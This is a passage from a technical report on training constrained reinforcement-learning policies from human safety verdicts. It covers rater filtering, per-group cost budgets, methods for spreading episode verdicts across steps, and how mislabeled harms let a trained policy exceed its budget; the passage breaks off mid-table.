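Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. Part of that advantage may come from more training data, and the small effect in the last row probably comes largely from discarding most of the responses. Comparing the mean with the majority vote is fairer because both give each response a single label, and the mean still did about 45% better. These models learned from preferences and had no cost budget, so the experiment doesn't show how the choice of label would affect a constrained policy.

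### When filtering removes a minority view

Before aggregating, researchers often discard raters who seem careless. In *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) showed people simulated motorway drives, each cut into five or six clips of six seconds. After each clip, participants rated its most dangerous moment from 0 to 10. The researchers first removed 177 of the 2,341 participants for not finishing or for finishing faster than the clips could play. They then dropped a participant's ratings of a drive if their correlation with the average ratings for that drive was below 0.3.

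The remaining 2,164 participants had 84 clips each to rate, or 181,776 ratings in total. After the second filter, 141,628 ratings remained, so the filter seems to have removed about 22%.

A correlation depends on the pattern of the ratings, not their level. Suppose the average ratings for a drive are 2, 3, 8, 5 and 3, with the peak where another car brakes. Someone who answers 4, 5, 10, 7 and 5 sees more danger throughout and passes with a correlation of 1. Someone who answers 7, 6, 3, 3 and 2 has a correlation of −0.54, so the filter drops the sequence. That person may have been clicking at random, or may have thought the car was following too closely before anyone braked.

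The filter also lets a lot of noise through. With only five clips, roughly 3 in 10 random sequences would have a correlation above 0.3. He and colleagues wanted to estimate how a typical viewer's sense of risk rises and falls, and the filter is reasonable for that. For safety costs, it could remove the people who noticed a danger that most viewers missed. It also makes the remaining raters look more consistent than the original group was.

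Filtering raters by behavior is safer than filtering by agreement because it doesn't require anyone to match the majority. Aroyo and colleagues, for example, looked for raters who worked suspiciously fast or gave all 350 conversations the same label. If an analyst does filter by agreement, the dropped ratings are worth checking. Random answers should not resemble each other, so if many of the dropped participants rated the same early clip as the most dangerous, they probably share a view. Repeat ratings would also help, since someone answering at random should not give consistent answers. *NUTMEG* (2025) separates shared views from noise with a statistical model related to Dawid and Skene's. The model estimates each annotator's competence and allows the true label to differ between groups of annotators, so it can discount spam without treating every group difference as error.

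### One budget or several

If real differences remain, the constrained policy can handle them in several ways. The simplest is to pool all the labels into one cost. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes this standard approach for language models, with one cost model trained on people's judgments of harmfulness and one limit on its expected value. Alternatively, each group of labelers can have its own cost and budget:

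maximize E[Σ r] subject to E[Σ c₁] ≤ d₁, E[Σ c₂] ≤ d₂, …

A third option is to limit the highest group cost. If every group has the same budget, this is equivalent to giving each group its own constraint, because the highest cost is within the limit exactly when every group's cost is. The two differ only when the budgets differ or when the aim is to minimize the highest cost.

In a hypothetical example, a platform has 100 posts and two groups of users. Group 1 has 80% of the users and group 2 has 20%. Both groups consider 5 of the posts harmful, and only group 2 considers another 35 harmful. The reward is the number of posts the platform keeps up, and a group's cost is the number of those posts that the group considers harmful.

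| Constraint | Posts kept up | Cost to group 1 | Cost to group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled cost of at most 10 | 98 | 3 | 38 |
| At most 10 for group 1 and 20 for group 2 | 80 | 0 | 20 |
| At most 10 for each group, or for the worst-affected group | 70 | 0 | 10 |

Under the pooled limit, the low cost to the larger group offsets a cost of 38 to the smaller one. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) describes a similar problem, which it calls "safety compensation", when a limit applies only to the average cost of a language model's responses. In this example, protecting group 2 to the same standard as group 1 reduces the number of posts by 28. The reduction would be larger if the policy couldn't distinguish the posts group 2 objects to, because it would also have to remove harmless ones.

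In this example the platform can always satisfy both groups by removing enough posts, but that stops working if removal can also do harm. Suppose the 35 disputed posts are by people describing their recovery from self-harm, and a third group considers each removal harmful. However many of the 35 the platform keeps, the costs to groups 2 and 3 from these posts add up to at least 35. If each group has a budget of 10, no policy can meet both budgets. The Lagrangian method would keep increasing the sum of the two constraints' Lagrange multipliers, without reporting an error, until the reward hardly affected the policy.

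An analyst can test for such conflicts before training by finding the smallest amount s that, added to every budget, makes all the constraints achievable. Here s is 7.5, since each budget would have to rise to 17.5. People then have to decide which group's budget should rise, and by how much. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes an algorithm meant to satisfy several harmlessness constraints at every stage of training, which is possible only if the constraints are compatible.

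Separate constraints also need enough labelers in each group. If 20 of 100 labelers belong to a group, the standard error of its average verdict is about 2.2 times that of all 100, other things being equal. With many small groups, one may have the highest measured cost only by chance. Gordon and colleagues' test data had ratings from 11,262 people, only 54 of whom were conservative Hispanic men.

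Demographics may be the wrong way to group labelers. Given only an annotator's demographic groups, Gordon and colleagues' model had an average error of 0.81, compared with 0.90 for the standard classifier and 0.61 for the full model. Group membership alone brought less than a third of the improvement. In Ali, Zhao and colleagues' data, agreement on toxicity within each group was also low, with an alpha between 0.33 and 0.44. It may make more sense to define groups by who bears the harm, for example by giving cyclists their own constraint on close passes.

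Some harms should perhaps not be open to this kind of bargaining. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) supports representing diverse values but argues that a set of non-negotiable objectives has to come first, even though this rules out many preferences people hold. A moderation policy could have a fixed limit on death threats, whatever any group of labelers thinks of them, and group budgets only for the disputed categories. Someone would still have to decide which harms belong under the fixed limit, and labelers may disagree about that too.

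## How does one verdict on a whole episode become a cost for each step?

A review committee may find that care harmed a patient without saying which of the stay's 18 four-hour steps was responsible. One option is to assign the whole cost to the last step. The training algorithm then has to infer which earlier decisions led to the harm, which is hard when the log contains few harms. Researchers have therefore sought ways to divide the cost among the steps, a problem they call credit assignment.

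Most of the studies below computed their verdicts from a simulator cost that was hidden from the learner. Two report tests with human feedback on control tasks, and another trained a chatbot on an existing dataset of human preferences. None used hospital, driving or moderation logs.

### Copying the verdict to every step

The simplest approach labels every step with its episode's verdict. This mislabels harmless steps in unsafe episodes, and the approach relies on repetition to correct those mistakes, since harmless steps also appear in safe episodes and harmful ones don't. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* builds on this idea with a method called RLSF (reinforcement learning from safety feedback).

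The labeler watches an episode and then judges it in segments of equal length. A segment is unsafe if it contains at least one unsafe step. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the estimated chances that each step is safe, then

chance that the segment is safe = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_k

Training a model on this product is unstable because the product shrinks quickly. If each of 100 steps has a 95% chance of being safe, the whole segment has a chance of only 0.6%. RLSF avoids the product by copying the segment's verdict to each of its steps and training an ordinary classifier on the steps. With enough data, the classifier's estimate for a given kind of step approaches

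p = G / (G + B)

where G is how often the step occurs in segments labeled safe and B is how often it occurs in segments labeled unsafe. The learned cost is 1 if p is below one half and 0 otherwise. The following counts are invented.

| Step | In unsafe segments | In safe segments | Estimated chance of being safe | Learned cost | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal driving | 100 | 900 | 90% | 0 | 0 |
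| Passing a cyclist too closely | 100 | 0 | 0% | 1 | 1 |
| Braking hard | 50 | 30 | 37.5% | 1 | 0 |

Braking is harmless here, but it often follows a close pass, so the classifier labels it harmful. Errors can only go in this direction, so the learned cost is never lower than the true cost. Any policy that stays within the budget on the learned cost therefore also stays within it on the true cost.

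This guarantee assumes that the labels contain no errors, that every kind of step appears in the labeled data, and that the classifier finds the best possible solution. Real labels do contain errors. Bluesky's labels missed 78% of the unsafe posts in one random sample. If labelers missed more than half of the segments with a close pass, the close pass would appear mostly in segments labeled "safe", and its learned cost would be 0.

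Even with perfect labels, a cost that is too high can make a policy needlessly cautious or leave no policy within the budget. Shorter segments reduce the problem but require more verdicts, and only segments of one step remove it.

A script that read the simulator's true cost supplied all the verdicts in the tests. In 7 of the 11 benchmark tasks, RLSF came within about 80% of the best result from a standard method that knew the cost. However, only seven of the tasks used one verdict per episode. In the other four, which had small obstacles, and in a separate set of driving scenarios, the script labeled every step. The untrained driving policy was so dangerous that every long segment would have been unsafe, leaving the classifier no safe segments for comparison. Real driving logs have the opposite problem, since almost all segments are safe.

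### The chance that nothing has gone wrong yet

Low, Gong and Kumar (2026), in *TraCeS*, keep the product that RLSF avoids but work with its logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. A neural network reads an episode step by step and estimates S_t, the chance that no violation has occurred by step t. Each step multiplies this chance by a factor between 0 and 1:

f_t = S_t / S_{t−1}, with S₀ = 1

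The product of all the factors is the chance that the whole episode is acceptable, and training adjusts the network until these products fit the verdicts. The cost of a step is then

c_t = −ln f_t

A step that leaves the chance of an acceptable episode unchanged has a cost of 0, and a step that halves it has a cost of 0.69. The labeler only has to judge whether the episode was acceptable, without knowing the true cost or the limit.

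This works only if violations are irreversible. If a later step could undo one, the chance of "no violation" would have to rise, which would require a factor above 1. Once care has injured a patient, that remains true, whereas a high lactate level can return to normal. Exceeding a limit on an average is also reversible. In Liang and colleagues' sepsis study, the budget allowed guideline violations in 10% of steps. A stay with one violation in its first five steps would be over that limit at 20%, but without further violations it would be back within the limit by the tenth step.

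Low and colleagues also set a new budget for the new costs. To require that at least a share D of episodes be acceptable, they limit the expected total cost to −ln D, which is about 0.105 for D = 0.9. A policy that meets this limit also meets the original requirement if the network's estimates are right, because the average of a logarithm can't exceed the logarithm of the average.

But the limit can be much stricter than it looks. Suppose the network gives acceptable episodes a 99% chance of being acceptable and unacceptable ones a 1% chance. An acceptable episode then has a cost of 0.01 and an unacceptable one a cost of 4.6, so the budget of 0.105 permits only about 2 unacceptable episodes in 100 instead of 10. With a more confident network, the budget would permit even fewer. To get a particular rate of harm, an analyst would have to measure a trained policy's actual rate and adjust D.

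Low and colleagues tested the method on 12 simulated robot tasks with verdicts computed from the hidden cost. Average cost stayed below the limit of 25 in every task, with about 2,600 to 8,800 labeled episodes per task. At the 20 minutes per chart that the Estonian protocol allows for a first screen, screening 2,600 hospital charts would take about 870 hours. With 1,000 labeled episodes, the averages still stayed below the limit. The method also collects new episodes as the policy changes, which is impossible with a fixed log.

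Most of these tests used more than one verdict per episode. In the runs with 1,000 labeled episodes, the network received a verdict every 20 steps, or 50 verdicts in a 1,000-step episode. Because violations are irreversible, these verdicts identify the 20-step window in which the episode first exceeded the limit. When the network received only a final verdict, average cost exceeded the limit in two of four tasks even with 5,000 labeled episodes, and in one of them it was 50.8, about twice the limit. A reviewer who can say roughly when the harm occurred therefore adds a lot of information for little extra work.

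The human study was much smaller. One person watched a simulated two-legged robot called HalfCheetah and marked whether it fell within 150 steps. The researchers trained each method three times, with 100 labeled episodes each time, and the same person judged 10 new episodes from each resulting policy without knowing which method produced them. The robot stayed upright in 66.7% of episodes with TraCeS, 50.0% with RLSF and 33.3% with a simpler method.

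Those percentages are 20, 15 and 10 episodes out of 30, and a gap of five episodes between TraCeS and RLSF could easily be chance. The researchers also turned off the reward, so they didn't test whether a policy could balance reward against cost. The study shows that the method can learn from a person's verdicts on a fall, which is much easier to recognize than harm from a drug.

### Differences between successive predictions

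Gelo and colleagues designed their method, RCI (redistribution-based cost inference), for a fixed log. A monitor stops each unsafe episode at its first violation, which gives the episode a cost of 1. Safe episodes have a cost of 0. The method then has three steps:

1. Train a model to predict an episode's final cost from what has happened so far.
2. Give each step the change in the prediction that it caused. A step that raises the predicted cost from 0.5 to 0.8 gets 0.3.
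3. At the last step, add whatever is missing so that the costs add up to the actual verdict.

The table applies RCI and TraCeS to an invented four-step drive that the monitor stopped.

| Step | Predicted final cost | RCI cost | Chance of no violation yet | TraCeS cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Joins traffic | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 2. Speeds up behind a truck | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.97 | 0.02 |
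| 3. Keeps closing the gap | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.89 | 0.09 |
| 4. Gets too close | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 2.88 |
| Total | | 1.00 | | 3.00 |

At step 4 the prediction rises by 0.10, and RCI adds another 0.10 because the model predicted 0.90 and the verdict was 1. RCI puts the largest cost on speeding up, because that is when a violation became likely, while TraCeS puts nearly all of the cost on the moment of the violation. A training algorithm can trace a late cost back to its causes if it has enough data, but this is easier when the cost comes early. In Zhou and colleagues' robotaxi study, the mistake usually came before the takeover, which suggests that the timing of the cost matters.

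A step can raise the prediction without causing the danger, and Gelo and colleagues acknowledge that their costs reflect statistical association, not causation. Confounding can therefore distort the cost of a single step. If ordering a high dose of a vasopressor raises the predicted chance of death from 10% to 40%, RCI gives the order a cost of 0.30, even if the drug improves the patient's chance of survival.

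The predictions for unfinished episodes also need checking. The training loss that Gelo and colleagues give scores only the prediction for the complete episode, but the earlier predictions determine which steps receive the cost. Since the monitor cuts unsafe episodes short, a model could do well on this loss by learning that short episodes are unsafe. It might then predict danger from the first step of every drive. Hospital stays that end in an early death could create the same problem.

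Gelo and colleagues tested RCI on two tasks, highway driving and a robot arm, using 5,000 simulated episodes for each. Coded rules marked the first violation. RCI reduced violations roughly fivefold, with no statistically clear loss of reward. They tried several budgets and evaluated the policy with the fewest violations. Choosing a policy this way from a real log would first require estimating how often each policy causes harm.

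### Whether the equivalence survives discounting

Gelo and colleagues prove that replacing the single cost at the end with RCI's costs doesn't change which policies meet the budget or which of them is best. This is because the differences between successive predictions add up to the last prediction, which the final correction replaces with the verdict. The total therefore equals the verdict even if the predictions are poor.

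However, the proof adds the costs without discounting them. Many algorithms instead multiply a cost t steps in the future by γᵗ, where γ is a discount factor slightly below 1, so that later costs count for less. Gelo and colleagues include this factor in both their definition of total cost and their training algorithm.

The equivalence fails with discounting. Take γ = 0.9 and number the steps of the drive from 0 to 3. The original label puts a cost of 1 on the last step, so its discounted cost is 0.9³ = 0.729. The costs from RCI give

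0.10 + 0.9 × 0.40 + 0.81 × 0.30 + 0.729 × 0.20 = 0.849

With a budget of 0.8, a policy that always produced this drive would be acceptable under the original label but not under RCI's costs. A drive in which the danger came without warning at the last step would still have a cost of 0.729, within the budget. The two sets of costs therefore permit different policies and can lead to different best policies.

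Discounting gives some safe drives a positive total cost. If the predictions are 0.10, 0.50, 0.20 and 0.10 and no violation follows, the step costs are 0.10, 0.40, −0.30 and −0.20. They add up to zero, but with a discount factor of 0.9 their discounted sum is 0.071.

The size of the error depends on how far back RCI moves the cost. With γ = 0.99, the drive above costs 0.984 instead of 0.970, which is a small difference. Moving a cost back by 100 steps would multiply its discounted value by about 2.7. To restore the equivalence, an analyst can have the model predict the discounted total and divide each difference by γᵗ:

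c_t = (prediction after step t − prediction before step t) / γᵗ

The discount then cancels the division, so the discounted sum equals the original 0.729. However, the division magnifies prediction errors late in an episode.

Another limitation applies with or without discounting. The proof covers episodes from any policy, but the log contains verdicts only for the logging policy's episodes. RCI's cost for a step depends on everything that came before it, so a cost model given only the current state and action will average over the histories in the log. A new policy may reach the same state through different histories, and its totals are then no longer guaranteed to match.

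### A few bad episodes among many unlabeled ones

*SafeMIL* is meant for logs in which someone has flagged a few bad episodes and left the rest unlabeled, though some of those may be just as bad. It draws a bag of K flagged episodes and a bag of K unlabeled ones, and trains a cost model to give the flagged bag a higher average total cost.

Large bags help because an unlabeled bag is more likely to contain a good episode. If a share α of the unlabeled episodes are good, the chance of at least one in the bag is

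1 − (1 − α)^K

When α is 10%, this probability is 10% for a single episode and 99.9% for a bag of 64. The paper concludes that the flagged bag has the higher cost with the same probability, but that conclusion requires all bad episodes to have about the same cost. Suppose bad episodes have an average cost of 100 and good ones 20, each with a standard deviation of 30. A flagged bag of 64 would then have the higher average cost only about 90% of the time. Larger bags still make the comparison much more reliable, since the figure for single episodes would be about 55%.

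For the tests, the researchers used the hidden cost in Liu and colleagues' offline benchmark to choose 50 bad episodes and 200 unlabeled ones. The bad episodes came from the quarter with the highest cost and the good ones from the quarter with the lowest, so the tests left out the intermediate cases, of which a real log would contain many.

Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, who also developed SafeMIL, allow for such cases in *OSIL* (2026). Their cost model compares a flagged episode with one from the mixed log and learns to give the flagged episode a higher cost. It also learns similar internal representations for steps that occur close together. They acknowledge that the comparison is sometimes wrong, because some episodes in the mixed log also have high costs. If 30% of the mixed log is as bad as the flagged set, about 15% of the comparisons will be the wrong way round. They argue that the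 comparison is still right on average and report that these errors did not harm results in their simulated tasks.

SafeMIL and OSIL both train a policy to imitate the log, but they use the learned cost differently. SafeMIL gives less weight to costly episodes and sets no limit on the cost, while OSIL does set a limit. Neither learned cost is a number of injuries, so an analyst can't directly set OSIL's limit at, say, five injuries per 100 episodes.

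Both methods depend on how the episodes were flagged. If most complaints about a robotaxi service come from city centers, the flagged drives will contain more pedestrians and traffic lights than the rest of the log. The cost model may then learn to assign high costs to driving in city centers, and a policy trained on it would avoid city centers instead of driving better there.

### Comparing two episodes

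Labelers may find it easier to say which of two episodes was safer than to rate either one. The usual way to turn such choices into costs is the Bradley–Terry model, in which

chance that episode 1 is judged safer = 1 / (1 + e^(C₁ − C₂))

Here C₁ and C₂ are the total learned costs of the two episodes. Equal costs give a 50% chance, and a difference of 2 gives the safer episode an 88% chance. Only the difference matters, so comparisons alone can't show where the budget lies. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) adds a safe-or-unsafe verdict for each episode. It treats each verdict as a comparison with an imaginary episode that is exactly at the limit and has a learned cost of 0.

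They argue that the Bradley–Terry model can rank every episode correctly and still underestimate the expected cost. Safety costs tend to be heavy-tailed, with a few episodes far worse than the rest. For example, a robot that hits one obstacle is often in a position to hit another. The model tends to learn a more symmetric spread of costs, which makes the worst episodes look less extreme than they are.

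Suppose the limit on average cost is 20, and a policy produces 90 episodes with a cost of 10 and 10 episodes with a cost of 150. The average is 24, so the policy exceeds the limit. A model that scores the safe episodes −2 and the unsafe ones 4 ranks them correctly and puts each on the right side of zero. But its average score is −1.4, which makes the policy look safe.

Li and colleagues' remedy is a "dead zone" above the limit. In training, the chance that an episode is unsafe becomes

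1 / (1 + e^(δ − C))

where C is the learned cost and δ is the width of the zone. An unsafe episode now has to score well above δ, not just above 0, before the model fits its label closely. This pushes up the costs of unsafe episodes and raises the average. The table shows the true average cost in three simulated navigation tasks, with the reward in parentheses.

| Task (limit) | Standard Bradley–Terry | With dead zone | RLSF | True cost known |
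|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal (20) | 27.0 (24.3) | 18.5 (23.4) | 8.2 (5.8) | 20.7 (23.5) |
| Push (35) | 41.9 (4.1) | 34.9 (3.2) | 20.1 (1.1) | 36.2 (4.8) |
| Button (40) | 50.8 (9.0) | 37.5 (8.7) | 4.3 (−2.0) | 38.3 (9.0) |

The standard model exceeded the cost limit in all three tasks, and in two of three others that capped a robot's speed. The dead zone kept the cost below the limit in all six. RLSF was safe but earned little reward, which Li and colleagues attribute to its overstated costs.

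These results support the argument about underestimation, but the dead zone doesn't recover how large the harms are. Li and colleagues prove only that it makes the tail heavier than the standard model does. In the example, the model would have to score the unsafe episodes above 18 to show that the policy exceeds the limit. If those episodes had cost 50 instead of 150, the true average would be 14 and the policy would be safe. Labelers would probably give the same verdicts and make the same choices in both cases, so no single value of δ could be right for both.

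Li and colleagues adjust δ during training until the model predicts the right share of unsafe episodes, but that share is 10% in either case. A severity grade would supply some of the missing information, and the two clinical teams in Klopotowska and colleagues' study agreed well on severity.

The method also assumes feedback without errors, and in the robot tasks an episode counts as safe if its true cost is within the limit. Li and colleagues' chatbot experiment used human preferences from an existing dataset, but an AI model judged the results. The chatbot experiment doesn't test how well the method divides a verdict among the steps of a long episode.

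Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026), in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, skip the cost model because its errors can build up over a long episode. Labelers say which of two segments shows better task performance and whether each is safe. The method, PreSa, trains the policy directly from these labels. It makes the actions in safe segments more likely and those in unsafe segments less likely, relative to a reference policy, while also following the performance preferences.

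Gong and colleagues report that PreSa performs well on control tasks with both synthetic and real human feedback. However, PreSa applies one verdict to every action in a segment, so harmless actions in an unsafe segment become less likely unless other segments correct this. It also produces no step costs for a clinician or engineer to inspect.

### Logs with almost no violations

All of these methods need examples of unsafe behavior, which a carefully run operation may not have. If an operator always stops a robot just before a collision, the log contains no collisions. But it does contain states in which the robot could not have avoided a collision without the operator's help, and an algorithm given no examples of violations will treat those states as safe.

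*Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) derives costs from a written description of the danger. Its method, PROCO, gives a language model a plain-language explanation of the recorded variables and the safety rule, then instructs it to write a cost function that is stricter than the rule. If unsafe examples are available (up to 100), the function has to flag every one. It also has to flag an acceptable share of the ordinary log, or the language model tries again.

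A second model learns from the log how the robot moves. PROCO uses it to simulate what might happen after each logged state, keeps the simulated episodes that the cost function marks as unsafe, and learns which states make a violation unavoidable. In simulated robot tasks, Xue and colleagues found that adding PROCO to existing algorithms reduced violations.

The cost labels come from a person's description and a language model's interpretation of it. Passing the check on 100 unsafe examples is limited evidence that the labels are right, because a function that misses 3% of unsafe states would still pass about 5% of the time. Without unsafe examples, the check can't detect missed harm. The movement model is least reliable in dangerous states because it was trained on logged behavior that avoided them.

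The approach suits rules such as "stay a meter away from people", which a program can check from recorded positions. It is less suited to "do not injure the patient", because a hospital log has no variable that distinguishes injury from illness. The language model would have to use proxies such as a lactate limit.

### Constraints inferred from what experts avoid

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning infers costs from expert behavior, without using verdicts. It assumes that experts earn as much reward as they can within a constraint, so if they never use an action that would earn more, the constraint must forbid it. Many different costs can explain the same behavior, so Yue, Li and Liu (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the whole set of costs that fit instead of trying to pick out the true one.

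In the invented hospital from the start of this report, treatment A cures 50% of patients and treatment B cures 70%. If expert doctors only ever use A, the method marks B as violating a constraint. It would do so whether B harmed 3% of patients or 30%, and even if the doctors avoided B because the hospital couldn't afford it. The method would not mark a third treatment that cured 40% and harmed 20%, because its lower cure rate already explains why the doctors avoid it.

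Yue and colleagues also assume that the reward is known and the expert's policy is optimal. When the budget is above zero, their analysis requires the expert to always make the same choice in the same situation. The best policy in the invented hospital violates that condition because it gives B to 37.5% of patients at random.

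## How do wrong labels change a constrained policy?

Training keeps a policy's recorded cost within the budget. If the labels are wrong, the true cost may be higher, and the policy then causes more harm than the budget allows. The true cost may also be lower, in which case the policy gives up reward to avoid harm that would not have happened. The size of either effect depends on how common the errors are and whether they are equally common for every action.

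### Errors that are equally common for every action

Let p be the share of cases in which a policy causes harm, a the false-alarm rate and m the missed-harm rate. The labels catch a share 1 − m of the harmful cases and wrongly flag a share a of the safe ones, so the recorded harm rate is

(1 − m)p + a(1 − p) = a + (1 − a − m)p

The policy meets a recorded budget d if this rate is at most d. As long as a and m add up to less than 1, the budget allows true harm of up to

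p = (d − a)/(1 − a − m)

With d = 0.05, a = 0.01 and m = 0.4, this is 0.04/0.59, or about 0.068. A budget set at 5 harms per 100 patients therefore allows about 6.8.

In the invented hospital, a cautious treatment cures 50 patients in 100 and harms 2, while a stronger one cures 70 and harms 10. The best policy gives the stronger treatment to 37.5% of patients when the labels are correct, and to about 60% with these error rates. This raises cures from 57.5 to 61.9 per 100 and actual harms from 5 to 6.8. The recorded harm rate is 5% in both cases, so anyone who relied on the labels would conclude that the second policy was better and equally safe.

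False alarms have the opposite effect, and small changes in their rate matter a lot because most cases are safe. The table keeps the missed-harm rate at 40% and the budget at 5%.

| False-alarm rate | True harm the budget allows |
|---|---|
| 0% | 8.3% |
| 1% | 6.8% |
| 2.1% | 5.0% |
| 4% | 1.8% |
| 6% | no policy qualifies |

False alarms and missed harms cancel out when a/m = d/(1 − d), where a is the false-alarm rate, m is the missed-harm rate and d is the budget. With a 5% budget, this happens when the false-alarm rate is one-nineteenth of the missed-harm rate.

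In the last row, a exceeds d. A policy that never harms anyone still has a recorded harm rate of 6%, so no policy can meet the budget, even if a perfectly safe one exists. The Maastricht trigger screen flagged 42% of the charts that had no adverse event. If a hospital used those flags as cost labels, no policy could meet any budget below 42%.

Lagrangian training would keep raising the multiplier without reporting an error, as with incompatible group budgets. The multiplier rises by at least α(a − d) each round, which is 0.1 when α is 10, a is 0.06 and d is 0.05. After 1,000 rounds it would be at least 100. With correct labels, a multiplier of 2.5 balances the two treatments in the invented hospital.

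False alarms also add up over an episode. If each of H steps has its own label, the expected recorded total is

aH + (1 − a − m) × (expected true total)

In an 18-step sepsis stay, a false-alarm rate of 1% per step adds 0.18 to the recorded cost, which exceeds a budget of 0.05 harms per stay. In a benchmark task with 1,000 steps and a limit of 25, a rate of 2.5% would use up the budget. Since every extra step adds to the recorded cost, a policy could lower that cost by ending episodes early, for example by discharging patients sooner.

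Errors of this kind do not change which of two policies looks safer if their episodes are equally long. The recorded cost rate still rises with the true cost rate, so the labels have the same effect as correct labels with a different budget.

### Errors that depend on the action

Suppose drug A harms 4% of patients within hours, so the hospital records every case. Drug B harms 12%, but three-quarters of the injuries appear after discharge and are never recorded. The recorded harm rates are therefore 4% for A and 3% for B. A 3.5% limit on the recorded rate would rule out A and allow B, even though B harms patients three times as often.

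A policy that can mix the two drugs must give B to at least half of the patients to stay within the limit, so it actually harms at least 8% of them. Lowering the limit to 3% raises the actual harm to 12%, because the policy must then give everyone B.

An average error rate would hide the difference in missed-harm rates between the two drugs. Suppose the log contains 900 patients who received drug A and 100 who received drug B. The hospital recorded 39 of the 48 injuries, for an overall missed-harm rate of 19%. The table compares this log with one with the same missed-harm rate for both drugs.

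| | Same rate for both drugs | All missed harms from B |
|---|---|---|
| Missed-harm rate in the log | 19% | 19% |
| Recorded harm from A | 3.25% | 4% |
| Recorded harm from B | 9.75% | 3% |
| Share of patients who may receive B under a 3.5% limit | at most 4% | at least 50% |
| True harm under that limit | 4.0% to 4.3% | 8% to 12% |

Training makes such errors more common than they were in the log, because it favors actions with high reward and low recorded cost, and an action whose injuries go unrecorded appears safer than it is. Doctors gave B to a tenth of patients, but a policy that gives it to everyone has a missed-harm rate of 75%. An error rate measured on the log therefore may not apply to the policy trained on it.

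Real labels have errors of this kind. A policy trained on near-crash labels from the SHRP 2 driving study could learn to pass cyclists closely but smoothly, because the search for near-crashes started with moments of harsh motion. A moderation policy trained on Bluesky's labels would get little training signal to act on the kinds of harm that the company doesn't label automatically, because none of the unsafe posts of those kinds in the random sample had a label.

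False alarms can also depend on the action. For example, a label based on death can make vasopressors look harmful because the sickest patients receive them.

### How an error passes through training

A typical algorithm for constrained training uses the labels in four stages, and an error in the first affects all the others.

1. The cost model learns to predict the recorded harm rate. More data make the prediction more precise without making it correct. With unlimited records of drug B, the model would predict 3%.
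2. The algorithm estimates the long-run cost of each action by adding the cost of the current step to the discounted long-run cost of the next one: Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + γQ(s′, a′). If every step's cost is too low by e, the long-run estimate can be too low by e/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.001 per step becomes 0.1.
3. The algorithm compares the estimated cost with the budget to set the multiplier. If the estimate is too low, the price of harm falls when it should rise.
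4. The policy moves toward actions that earn more reward at this price, including those whose cost the model underestimates most.

With a simulator, researchers could run the new policy and find the labeling mistake by measuring the true safety cost. A fixed log contains no episodes from the new policy, and new records from the same hospital would have the same gaps.

Li and colleagues could see this failure because they measured both the learned and the true cost of their policies. The policies trained with the standard Bradley–Terry model exceeded the true cost limit in both the Goal and Button tasks, but their average learned costs were only 0.12 and −0.51, against a learned cost limit of 0.

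In the Button task, the cost model's accuracy did not predict whether the policy would stay within the limit. The standard model sorted safe from unsafe episodes with 82% accuracy, but its policy exceeded the limit, while the policy trained with the dead-zone model stayed within it even though that model was only 80% accurate.

### Low cost estimates from correct labels

Long-run costs can come out too low even if every label is right. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, trace this to the way algorithms respond when a policy exceeds its budget. The algorithm looks for actions with the lowest estimated cost. Even if the estimates are right on average, the lowest one is likely to be an estimate that is too low by chance. If ε is an error with an average of zero,

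E[min(Q + ε)] ≤ min Q

where the minimum is over the available actions. Suppose ten treatments each harm 5% of patients, and the log has 200 cases of each. The lowest of the ten observed rates will be about 2.8% on average. A 3% budget would then seem to permit one of the treatments, although none of them is safe enough.

Gao and colleagues ran two standard algorithms, CPO and PID Lagrangian, in several simulated tasks and compared the estimated long-run costs with the average cost of 1,000 episodes under the current policy. The estimates were consistently too low for both algorithms. The error also spreads, because an action that wrongly seems safe lowers the estimated cost of the states that lead to it.

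The simulator supplied the cost of each step, so mislabeling did not cause these underestimates. In a real log, missed harms would lower the estimates further. More data reduces the errors due to chance but does not correct for missed harms, so the two problems need different solutions.

### Why errors in the reward do less damage

Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization*, argue that errors in estimated reward are harmless as long as they preserve the order of the actions, while underestimated costs can lead to an unsafe policy. This is because training compares the rewards of different policies with each other but compares cost with a fixed limit. Adding the same amount to every policy's reward does not change their ranking, but subtracting the same amount from every policy's cost lets through policies whose true cost exceeds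 the limit.

The invented hospital shows what each error does when the budget is 5%.

| Error about the stronger treatment | Share who receive it | Cures per 100 | Harms per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5% | 57.5 | 5 |
| Cure rate recorded as 90% instead of 70% | 37.5% | 57.5 | 5 |
| Cure rate recorded as 40% instead of 70% | 0% | 50 | 2 |
| Harm rate recorded as 5% instead of 10% | 100% | 70 | 10 |

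Overstating the stronger treatment's cure rate has no effect, because the budget already determines how many patients can receive it. Understating the rate enough to make that treatment look less effective than the other results in 7.5 fewer cures per 100 patients, but no extra harm. Only the error in the harm rate makes the policy exceed the budget.

The claim about order is slightly too strong for a constrained problem. When a hospital treats several groups of patients, the best use of the budget depends on how many extra cures each additional harm brings in each group. An error can distort those amounts even if it preserves the order of treatments within every group. The resulting policy would cure fewer patients than the budget allows, but it would still meet the budget if the cost labels were correct.

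### Experiments with deliberately wrong labels

Four teams that turn sparse verdicts into costs also tested how well their methods work with wrong labels. All four used simulated tasks and added the errors by a rule.

Low and colleagues flipped the label on each partial episode with a fixed probability, in both directions. They used 1,000 labeled episodes per run and a limit of 25. The table shows the average true cost of the trained policies and, in the last column, the loss of reward.

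| Task | No flips | 5% | 10% | 20% | Reward lost at 20% |
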